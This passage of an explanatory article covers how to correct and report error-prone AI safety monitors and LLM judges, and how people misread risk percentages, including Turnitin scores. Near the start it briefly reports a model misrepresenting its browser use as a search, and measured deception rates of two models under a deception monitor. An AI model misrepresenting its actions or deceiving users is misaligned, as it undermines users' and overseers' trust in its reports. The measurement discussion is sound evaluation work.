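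OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its typical forecast of how often a behavior would occur was off by a factor of 1.5, and that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the measured rate was 35.2.

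The same evaluator labelled the responses before and after release, so even a perfect forecast would not have shown that the harassment rate was right. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from evaluators that "may be imperfect". If the evaluator wrongly flagged 30 of every 100,000 harmless responses and had a recall of 80 percent, the true rate would be about 21 per 100,000 rather than the measured 46.6. The measured rates also leave out business customers, software developers' traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

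### Confidence intervals and prediction-powered inference

A confidence interval for a corrected percentage has to allow for uncertainty about the evaluator as well as the limited number of responses it checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that does both. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, the margin on either side of the estimate is:

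margin = 1.96 × √(A + B + C) / (recall − false positive rate)

- A = flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / number of items without human labels
- B = (1 − true share)² × false positive rate × (1 − false positive rate) / number of harmless items with human labels
- C = true share² × recall × (1 − recall) / number of harmful items with human labels

Suppose a monitor flags 2.1 percent of 100,000 responses, and people label another 2,000 chosen at random from the same traffic. They find 28 harmful responses. The monitor flags 24 of these and 20 of the 1,972 harmless ones, so its recall is 86 percent and its false positive rate is 1.0 percent. Correcting the 2.1 percent for these error rates gives an estimate that 1.3 percent of responses are harmful, with a margin of error of 0.56 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which is estimated from only 20 wrong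 flags.

An interval that ignores the monitor's errors would be 2.1 percent plus or minus 0.09 points, which is narrow and far from the corrected estimate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals that ignored such errors almost never contained the true value, while intervals from their own method contained it about 95 percent of the time.

Prediction-powered inference instead uses the human labels to measure the error in the monitor's flagged share, then subtracts that error from the flagged share of the other responses. In the example, the monitor flags 2.2 percent of the labelled responses and people find 1.4 percent harmful, so the flagged share is 0.8 percentage points too high. Subtracting 0.8 points from the 2.1 percent flagged among the other responses gives 1.3 percent.

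A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the monitor gets:

estimate = harmful share in labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of other items − flagged share in labelled sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 the monitor has no effect. The method uses the λ that gives the narrowest interval, and here that λ is about 0.53.

| Method | Estimate | Margin in percentage points |
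|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 2.1% | 0.09 |
| Human labels only | 1.4% | 0.51 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.3% | 0.56 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.3% | 0.49 |
| PPI++ | 1.3% | 0.38 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse here than using the human labels alone. PPI++ is about as precise as 3,600 human labels would be without a monitor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that prediction-powered methods are more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labelled items are a random sample of the data.

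Prediction-powered inference can give a badly wrong estimate if the labelled items are not a random sample. Suppose the developers build a labelled set in which half the responses are harmful, and the monitor has a recall of 84 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The monitor flags 42.5 percent of this set, which is 7.5 points below the true rate. Prediction-powered inference adds those 7.5 points to the raw flagged rate of 2.1 percent and gives 9.6 percent, while the Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 1.3 percent. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the labelled set has a different base rate, as long as the evaluator's error rates stay the same.

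Random samples are impractical for measuring very rare harms. If 0.15 percent of users are in crisis, a random sample of 2,000 contains three such users on average, and could easily contain none or six. A developer who deliberately collects more harmful examples can measure recall better, but then needs the Rogan-Gladen correction and a very accurate estimate of the false positive rate to estimate how common the harm is.

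### Comparing two models with the same evaluator

Developers sometimes defend uncorrected figures on the ground that an evaluator's errors affect both models in a comparison equally. If its recall and false positive rate really are the same for both models, this is largely true:

difference in flagged shares = (recall − false positive rate) × true difference

The evaluator then makes the difference look smaller than it is but doesn't reverse it, provided that recall exceeds the false positive rate.

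The defence fails if the monitor's error rates differ between models. Suppose OpenAI's deception monitor had a recall of 84 percent for both models but wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of o3's honest responses and 1.0 percent of gpt-5-thinking's. Both models would then have a true deception rate of 1.3 to 1.4 percent, and the difference between their flagged rates would come from the monitor's errors. OpenAI published only one precision figure and one recall figure for the monitor, so outsiders can't rule this out from the monitoring figures.

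In a section added to the system card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking's chain of thought was easier to monitor than o3's on average, which is a reason to expect the evaluator's error rates to differ between the two models. Other tests still support the claim that the newer model deceives less. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, its evaluation classified 87 percent of o3's responses as deceptive and 9 percent of gpt-5-thinking's. Only enormous evaluator error could explain that gap. The evidence that gpt-5-thinking deceives less is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much less it deceives in ordinary use.

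*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that evaluator error can reverse which of two models appears more accurate. Two evaluators, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows the estimated difference, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

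| Method | Mistral Large as evaluator | Gemma 4 31B as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

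The wrong model looked better in the uncorrected figures, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake worse. In all four cases the confidence interval excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Separate error rates produced intervals too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ identified the better model, but its estimate of the difference was about three times too large.

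This happened because the evaluators could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Mistral Large was only 9 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer from Gemma 3 than an incorrect one, compared with 38 points for Qwen 2.5. This gap between the two acceptance rates is called Youden's J, and the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by it. When J is 0.1, a 2-point error in the numerator becomes a 20-point error in the result.

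The problem was harder to foresee on the mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the evaluators' J did not differ clearly between them. Yet the uncorrected figures put Gemma 3 about 4 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. The PPI++ estimates were off by only a little more than a point, and their intervals contained the true difference. These results show that checking an evaluator on one model's answers is not enough to trust it on another's. They don't show how often comparisons reverse, because Fiedler chose biology as an example of failure and did not test safety evaluators.

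### When an evaluator flags nothing

A flagged share of 0 percent can't be corrected, because the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives zero or a negative number, whatever the recall.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, including problems with confirming orders and keeping track of the cart.

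The evaluator had recorded many such problems, but its notes did not affect the result. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but all 220 passed because the check could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The evaluator's scoring categories did not cover mistakes with carts or confirmations, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about them under "brand voice".

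The batch of 100 came from one product, and its test conversations overrepresented complicated orders, which the check handled worst. A single analyst did most of the review. These limitations affect how far the miss rate applies elsewhere, but in any batch, a result of zero flags can mean that the evaluator missed defects. With no flags among 100 conversations, the 95 percent upper limit for the flagged share is 3.7 percent. If the evaluator caught every defective conversation, the limit for the defective share would also be about 3.7 percent. If it caught 20 percent of them, the limit would be about 18 percent, and if it caught none, every conversation could be defective.

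## How people read these percentages

For about fifty years, psychologists have studied how people interpret risk percentages. Most experiments concern medical tests, weather forecasts and court evidence, and most participants are students, doctors or paid online volunteers. Very few experiments use safety classifier scores, but these are also presented as percentages, so readers can make the same mistakes.

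### Swapping two probabilities

Readers often mistake a detector's recall for its precision. When they learn that it flags 90 percent of harmful items, they assume that 90 percent of flagged items are harmful. For the detector in the earlier example, recall was 90 percent and precision was 4 percent when 1 in 1,000 conversations was harmful.

Doctors make mistakes with percentages from medical tests. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues gave 60 medical students, residents and attending physicians at Harvard this question, quoted in NEJM's *“Numbers Traps” in Clinical Practice*: if a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5 percent, how likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? The answer is about 2 percent. As an explanation in The BMJ shows, of 1,000 people tested, 1 is ill and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so the chance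 is about 1 in 50. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer, from 27 of them, was 95 percent, which is 100 minus the false positive rate.

In 2014, Manrai and colleagues put the same question to 24 attending physicians, 26 residents and a few students. Fewer than a quarter got it right, according to Sinai EM, an emergency medicine teaching site.

Base rate neglect is the tendency to judge a case by the evidence about it and ignore how rare such cases are. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (1982), David Eddy documented a more direct error, in which doctors confused two different probabilities. He told them that a patient had a 1 percent chance of breast cancer before a mammogram, and that the test detects 79 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy women. The chance of cancer after a positive result is then about 8 percent, but roughly 95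 of 100 doctors in his informal sample put it at about 75 percent. When asked why, they usually said they had assumed that the chance of cancer after a positive test was about the same as the chance of a positive test in a woman with cancer.

In court, the same error is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The error is to treat the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the US Supreme Court reviewed a trial in which an expert had testified that 1 person in 3 million would match a DNA sample. The prosecutor prompted the expert to restate this as a 99.99967 percent chance that the sample came from the defendant (the correct subtraction gives 99.99997 percent). In a country of 300 million people, about 100 would match, so the match alone can't support such a figure. The Court explained the fallacy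 but reversed a ruling that had set the conviction aside, because there was other evidence.

Companies can cause the same confusion when they explain their own error rates. Turnitin, whose software checks students' work for copied and AI-written text, has told teachers that a sentence it highlights as AI-written has a "~4% chance" of being human-written. That is correct if 4 percent of highlighted sentences are human-written. If the tool highlights 4 percent of all human-written sentences, the chance depends on how much AI text there is. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 sentences, and the tool highlights 85 of the AI-written sentences and 36 of the 900 human-written ones. About 30 percent of the highlighted sentences are then human-written. If a student wrote an essay without AI, every highlighted sentence in it is human-written under either definition.

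### Not knowing what the percentage counts

A percentage also needs a reference class, the set of cases it is a percentage of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on 3 out of 10 days with weather like today's. Participants chose between that meaning and two others, that it will rain for 30 percent of the time or that it will rain in 30 percent of the region.

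| City | People surveyed | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most common reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | 30% of days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | 30% of the time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | 30% of the time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | 30% of the time |
| Athens | 108 | None | 30% of the time |

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in each of the four European cities. In all four, it was also the meaning that people most often chose as the least appropriate. When people explained the forecast in their own words, several thought it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

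People who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct meaning (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website explained a 30 to 70 percent chance as rain that was "possible" and would fall "in some places", which suggests that the figure describes an area. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues later found the same misreadings among 450 American college students. Begley reports in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* that Joslyn thinks only about half the population knows the intended meaning.

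The misreadings made little difference to when people would take an umbrella. On average, people who understood the forecast as meteorologists do would take one at a 56 percent chance of rain. The threshold was 54 percent for those who read the percentage as a share of time and 51 percent for those who read it as a share of area.

Misreading a percentage can matter more in other settings, such as medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that 3 to 5 of every 10 patients have such problems, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters.

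People also differ in how they read the confidence figures that some AI systems show with their answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight regular AI chatbot users aged 16 to 29, who were shown designs with labels such as "85%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between readings during a single interview. Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but they show that people can interpret a plain percentage with the word "confidence" in all of these ways.

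### Turnitin's AI-writing percentage

Turnitin's AI-writing percentage is a flagged share: the percentage of a document's sentences that are labelled "AI". According to Turnitin's guide, as updated for a new version of the English detector in October 2026, a model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and sentences above a threshold get the label. The guide doesn't give the threshold. The count leaves out headings, lists, tables, references and anything else the software doesn't recognise as ordinary prose.

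If an essay has 50 such sentences and 20 exceed the threshold, the teacher sees 40 percent. That is the share of sentences flagged, not the chance that the student used AI or the chance that the student cheated, which also depends on what the course allows. Teachers who read the share as a chance can misjudge which students are more likely to have used AI. An essay with one pasted AI paragraph might score 25 percent and leave little doubt that AI wrote part of it. A short essay might score 100 percent although the student wrote much of it. Turnitin warns that its predictions for documents of only a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing".

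The University of Wisconsin-Superior's *Canvas* guide for teaching staff presents the share as a probability, saying that a higher score means a higher chance that AI wrote or altered the submission. Further down, it says that a positive score suggests some percentage of the text was AI-generated, so staff receive both readings. It adds that a score of 50 percent does not mean exactly 50 percent of the text. That is a reasonable warning about errors, since Turnitin says that a document with that score could contain as much as 65 percent AI writing.

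The university's guide also describes the score as an average of the scores for segments of text. This average can differ greatly from the share of sentences that score above a threshold. If every sentence in an essay scored 0.6, the average would be 60 percent, but the share would be 100 percent with a threshold of 0.5 and zero with a threshold of 0.7.

The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that Turnitin's tool flags a sentence only if it reaches a confidence threshold of 98 percent. It then concludes that if the tool reports 40 percent AI text, "it is 98% confident that is the case". But the threshold applies to each sentence and does not give the confidence in the total for the document. Even if the tool had a 98 percent chance of being right about each of 40 flagged sentences, and its errors were independent, it would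 have only a 45 percent chance of being right about all 40. The total could also be too low, because the tool misses some AI text. The university added that it was seeking more detail about the tool's sensitivity and specificity.

These percentages have led to disciplinary cases. Adelphi University in New York punished a student, Orion Newby, after Turnitin gave his essay a score of 100 percent. The university thought the score suggested AI had produced the essay, according to *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. Newby, who had help from the university's tutors, sued. A judge reversed the punishment and ordered the university to expunge his record, CBS News reported.

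In England and Wales, the student complaints ombudsman (OIA) partly upheld a complaint from an international student whose case began with a high Turnitin percentage. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) criticises the university for not showing what evidence led its panel to conclude that the student's use of AI amounted to misconduct. The university also hadn't considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native English speakers. This case doesn't establish that the panel mistook the share of text flagged as AI-written for the probability that the student had used AI, but it does show how much weight an institution can put on the number.

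Some institutions give the score from Turnitin's AI detector less weight. Australian Catholic University told reporters that it immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence (RNZ, 2025). Turnitin itself advises against relying on the score alone, and its *How should I review the AI Writing report?* describes proper use as treating the score as a "single data point".

### Decimals and head counts

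Decimals can make a figure look better supported than it is. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez et al., 2014) found that people take a precise estimate as a sign that the estimator is confident. A reader could therefore take the four decimal places in OpenAI's 99.9534 percent as evidence of careful measurement, although sampling error alone made most of them meaningless.

Decimals don't always make a number more convincing. Witteman and colleagues (2011) showed more than 3,000 adults an invented disease risk from an online calculator, as a whole number for some and with decimals for others. People found the whole numbers more believable and remembered them better. The two results are compatible, since a person who gives decimals can seem confident without being believed. Neither experiment used figures close to 100 percent, where most of the information is in the decimals, as in OpenAI's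 harassment forecasts.

People also react differently to the same risk when it is stated as a percentage than when it is stated as a number of people. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Some read that patients like him had a 20 percent chance of committing a violent act, and 21 percent of this group refused to discharge him. Others read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit a violent act, and 41 percent of that group refused. The count probably made readers picture the violent patients.

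People can give more weight to the number of cases than to the total those cases come from. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), students rated cancer as riskier when told it kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when told it kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second risk is almost twice as high.

OpenAI's estimate of users in distress can be written as "0.15 percent of users" or "1.2 million people", and the experiments suggest that the count will alarm readers more. A company or newspaper can therefore make the problem look smaller by reporting the percentage or larger by reporting the count.

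### Trust in an AI's stated confidence

A confidence score is useful only if it changes what the reader believes or does, and the change is justified. Warren and colleagues tested the first condition with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answer versions were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw no indicator, some saw only source icons, and the rest saw high or low confidence shown as a label, a speech bubble, a sentence in the answer, or a percentage (85% or 30%).

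The confidence signals had a very small effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Confidence of 85 percent should lead to very different expectations than confidence of 30 percent, so people evidently relied mostly on other things. They also weren't good at judging the answers themselves, rating correct ones at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63.

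The researchers then told people whether the answer was correct and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. Trust rose by 0.45 points after correct answers and fell by 1.42 points after wrong ones. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, so they recommend cautious indicators. But the combination of confidence and correctness explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in how trust changed, compared with 46 percent for correctness alone. Part of the extra fall may also have occurred because high confidence tended to make people's first impressions more favourable, so their trust had further to fall.

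The interviews suggested stronger reactions than the experiment did. One person said that a confident wrong answer would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI. The interviews were also a poor guide to how people respond to percentages. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, but people in the experiment trusted the chatbot slightly less with a percentage than with a label.

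*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people benefit when a model's scores are calibrated. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw 20 rain forecasts each and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 workers decided whether to approve each of 20 loans after seeing a model's estimate of the chance of repayment. After each decision, they learned what had happened and rated their trust in the model.

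Recalibration reduced the scores' expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percent for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 percent for loans. But it had no clear effect on people's trust or on how closely their decisions followed the scores.

This is not surprising, because nobody could reliably notice an error of that size in 20 cases. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 forecasts of 80 percent, the share that come true will typically differ from 80 percent by about 9 points through chance alone. Many guard models have calibration errors of about 9 percent or more, so someone who uses their scores now and then would not notice those errors either.

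The workers did react when the scores were worthless. In one version, the researchers chose the outcomes at random, so the scores had no connection to them. Trust was lowest in this version, and the workers' decisions followed the scores less closely than when similar scores came with real outcomes. People can therefore learn to discount a bad score if they see the outcomes quickly and repeatedly, but a legislator who reads a system card gets no such feedback.

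Another adjustment did change behavior. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues exaggerated the calibrated scores to compensate. Their formula turns 80 percent into about 94 percent and 20 percent into about 13 percent. In both experiments, people's decisions followed the scores more closely when the scores were exaggerated than when they were only calibrated. This does not show that the decisions were better, and the displayed numbers were no longer calibrated. A reader who took the 94 percent literally, or passed it on to someone else, would be overstating an 80 percent probability.

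An earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), which Nizri and colleagues summarise, did report better decisions when an AI adviser appeared more confident than it should have been. People followed its advice more often, and their final answers were more accurate. This can work if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight, but if the advice is bad, the same exaggeration would lead them to make more mistakes.

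*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li et al., 2024) found that miscalibrated confidence, including overconfidence, made people's decisions worse and was difficult for them to detect. In a second experiment, telling people how well calibrated the AI was helped them recognise the problem, but they trusted the uncalibrated AI so little that they ignored good advice too, and their decisions did not improve.

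Other studies also found limited effects. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which a model's stated confidence hardly affected trust, while its stated and observed accuracy mattered more. In another by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case but did not by themselves improve the joint decisions. In most of these experiments, people gave the number little weight, whether or not more was warranted, so the results don't support the simple fear that people believe any machine that reports high confidence.

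### Judges, politicians and other professionals

Few experiments have tested people who hold public office, but one used numbers almost identical to those of a safety classifier. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave American federal magistrate judges a case about a barrel that had rolled loose and injured a passer-by. They told the judges that workers are careless in securing 1 barrel in 1,000, and that a barrel has a 90 percent chance of breaking loose if secured carelessly and a 1 percent chance if secured properly. The judges had to estimate the probability that the workers had been careless with this barrel.

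The correct answer is 8 percent, which is also the precision of a detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate when 1 item in 1,000 is harmful. About 40 percent of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25 percent, and another 40 percent chose 76 to 100 percent. The judges had all the information they needed. They did better than the doctors in Casscells and colleagues' study, but they only had to choose one of four ranges.

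The best evidence on how politicians read figures concerns the effect of their existing views. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish local politicians tables of user satisfaction with two providers of a public service. The politicians interpreted the tables less accurately when the correct answer conflicted with their views on private and public provision. Giving them more evidence made this worse. A politician who already supports or opposes AI regulation could misread the share of items a classifier flags in the same way. Laboratory studies of students with no stake in the answer would not show this problem.

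People with professional experience of a subject can still misunderstand uncertainty about it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI forecasts of staffing needs with nurses and shift planners. The forecasts came with 95 percent prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value 95 times out of 100. Participants often misinterpreted the intervals. The intervals also made them less confident in their decisions, which is not necessarily bad because the forecasts really were uncertain, but lower confidence does little good if people misunderstand the reason for it.

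Results from students and online panels apply in part to senior decision makers. Doctors, judges and students all confuse the two conditional probabilities, so there is good reason to expect legislators and executives to do the same. But the effects may differ in size. Online workers in the rain experiment earned one dollar, and most of Warren and colleagues' participants spent a few minutes on a screenshot that had no consequences for them. An executive may have an analyst to consult and a strong reason to ask questions, or may have very little time and a strong reason to stay quiet. The small effects of confidence signals on chatbot users are therefore weak evidence of how a minister would react to a score of 0.97 in a briefing.

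### Whether readers or figures are to blame

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion about rain mainly to forecasters, who leave out the reference class and force people to guess it, rather than to people simply being bad at reasoning with probabilities. An earlier study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, had already concluded that people misunderstood which event the probability referred to, not probability itself. Some of the people interviewed in 2002 found the right idea on their own. A young woman in Athens explained a 30% chance of rain by saying that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of them tomorrow.

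The medical questions are open to a similar objection. Casscells and colleagues didn't state what share of ill people the test detects, so the doctors had to assume that it detects them all. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 experiments, students answered 16 percent of such problems correctly when given probabilities and 46 percent when given counts of cases.

This explanation fits the confusion over reference classes best. Turnitin's percentage would be harder to misread if the teacher's screen showed the word "sentences" next to it. But a definition in a separate guide may not be enough. Turnitin publishes one, and the University of Wisconsin-Superior links to it from the same page that misstates what the percentage means. Italian weather websites also warned that a 70 percent chance of rain does not mean rain for 70 percent of the time, but most people in Milan chose a wrong interpretation,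 perhaps because few had seen the warning.

Swapped probabilities are harder to correct through better presentation. More than half of the students' answers were still wrong when the information was given as counts, and many judges made mistakes with complete information in percentages. Readers of public documents often have less information than either group, because companies don't always publish a detector's false positive rate or the base rate.

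## Formats that keep the number

A company that knows its detector's error rates can report the same result as a percentage, a count, a picture, a range or a likelihood ratio. These formats differ in how much arithmetic the reader must do and in what information they omit.

### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies give every figure as a count from one starting group. For the detector in the earlier example, that group could be 10,000 conversations. A frequency tree divides it step by step:

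- 10,000 conversations
  - 100 harmful
    - 90 flagged
    - 10 not flagged
  - 9,900 harmless
    - 198 flagged
    - 9,702 not flagged

Natural frequencies let a reader work out the share of flags that are correct from two counts, because the counts already include the base rate. With 90 correct flags and 198 false ones, the share is 90 out of 288, or 31 percent. A reader given percentages instead (a 1 percent base rate, a 90 percent detection rate and a 2 percent false positive rate) first has to weight the detection and false positive rates by the base rate.

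Counts can mislead when they don't start from the same group of conversations. "The detector flags 90 of 100 harmful conversations and 2 of 100 harmless ones" suggests that 90 of every 92 flags are right, which is true only if harmful and harmless conversations are equally common.

In 2016, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of experiments with natural frequencies (*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*), which they published the following year. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that, on average, 24 percent of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4 percent with probabilities. The format therefore produces six times as many right answers, but about three in four people still get the answer wrong.

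Professional groups do better with natural frequencies than with probabilities, but the gain varies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students gave the right answer 7 percent of the time with probabilities and 45 percent with natural frequencies. On the task where natural frequencies helped most, the figures were 1 and 59 percent. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers were right 19.7 percent of the time with probabilities and 38.8 percent with natural frequencies.

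The largest improvement came with teaching. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21 percent of 160 gynaecologists could use probabilities to work out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram. After they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, 87 percent could. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the lesson, and few readers of a system card will have had such a lesson.

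Weber and colleagues studied the errors people make with natural frequencies. Many people converted the counts back into probabilities and then went wrong in the harder calculation, perhaps because school had taught them to solve such problems that way.

These experiments test whether people can work out an answer they haven't been given. A company that knows its detector's precision can state it directly, as in "of 288 flagged conversations, 90 were harmful". The low success rates are therefore a reason to state the result as well as the counts behind it. They don't show that three in four people would misunderstand the result if they were given it.

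Natural frequencies make assumed counts look like observed ones. "100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful" reads as though somebody had checked 10,000 conversations. If the 100 comes from a guess about the base rate, the 31 percent also depends on that guess.

### Icon arrays and fact boxes

An icon array draws one small symbol for each case. For the detector, it could be a grid of 288 figures, 90 of them dark. According to *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, the editorial of a collection of studies, such grids helped medical patients with poor number skills the most. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, describes mixed findings for pictures in general and stresses that other features of the problem, such as whether it uses counts, also affect performance.

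Rare harms are hard to show in a grid of symbols. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a grid of 10,000 conversations would contain 10 harmful ones, 9 of them flagged, and about 200 harmless ones flagged by mistake. A grid that showed only the flagged conversations would be readable but would leave out the harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

A fact box is a short table that compares outcomes with and without a treatment. The detector's fact box could look like this, if reviewers read only what it flags:

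| Of 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations that reviewers never see | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations that reviewers read | 0 | 198 |

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested fact boxes for medicines in two randomised trials, published in 2009. Participants saw real drug advertisements with either the usual small print or a fact box. In one trial, 68 percent of people with the box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 percent of those without it. In the other, 72 percent of people with the box correctly stated how much a statin reduces risk, compared with 9 percent of those without it. The usual small print is a weak comparison, so the trials don't show that a box is better than a clear paragraph with the same figures.

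### Ranges and trust

Organisations often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They first gave 1,122 people a short text with a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. One group saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

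On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Across four such experiments with 4,249 people, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the caveat by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with a caveat (0.21). One experiment used figures on immigration, a subject on which opinions differ sharply, and people's views on it didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

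The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered questions about it. Some had seen a rate of "3.9%", some "an estimated 3.9%", and some "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers noticed the uncertainty in the last version, and that version had no measurable effect on trust.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in twelve countries. On a seven-point scale, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and a caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, the range had no significant effect on trust in the number or the source, while the caveat again lowered trust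 in the number.

In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made Norwegians trust the information less, though an American trial found no significant drop. Older studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that 8 to 20 percent of people took a range as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence, while 25 to 49 percent took it as a sign of honesty and competence.

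A range can also have no effect on how uncertain readers think a number is. In Kerr and colleagues' British study, people who read that about 555 people a day were dying, "range between 439 and 698", rated the figure as no more uncertain than people who saw 555 alone. When Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of a range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was didn't change significantly. The word "estimated" didn't make readers notice any uncertainty either.

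For a safety classifier, these trials support giving a numerical range instead of a vague caveat. They also suggest that readers won't judge the width of the range for themselves. A reader could treat "between 4 and 48 percent" much like "between 26 and 37 percent" unless the text explains that the first range is too wide to support a decision.

### What a sampling interval leaves out

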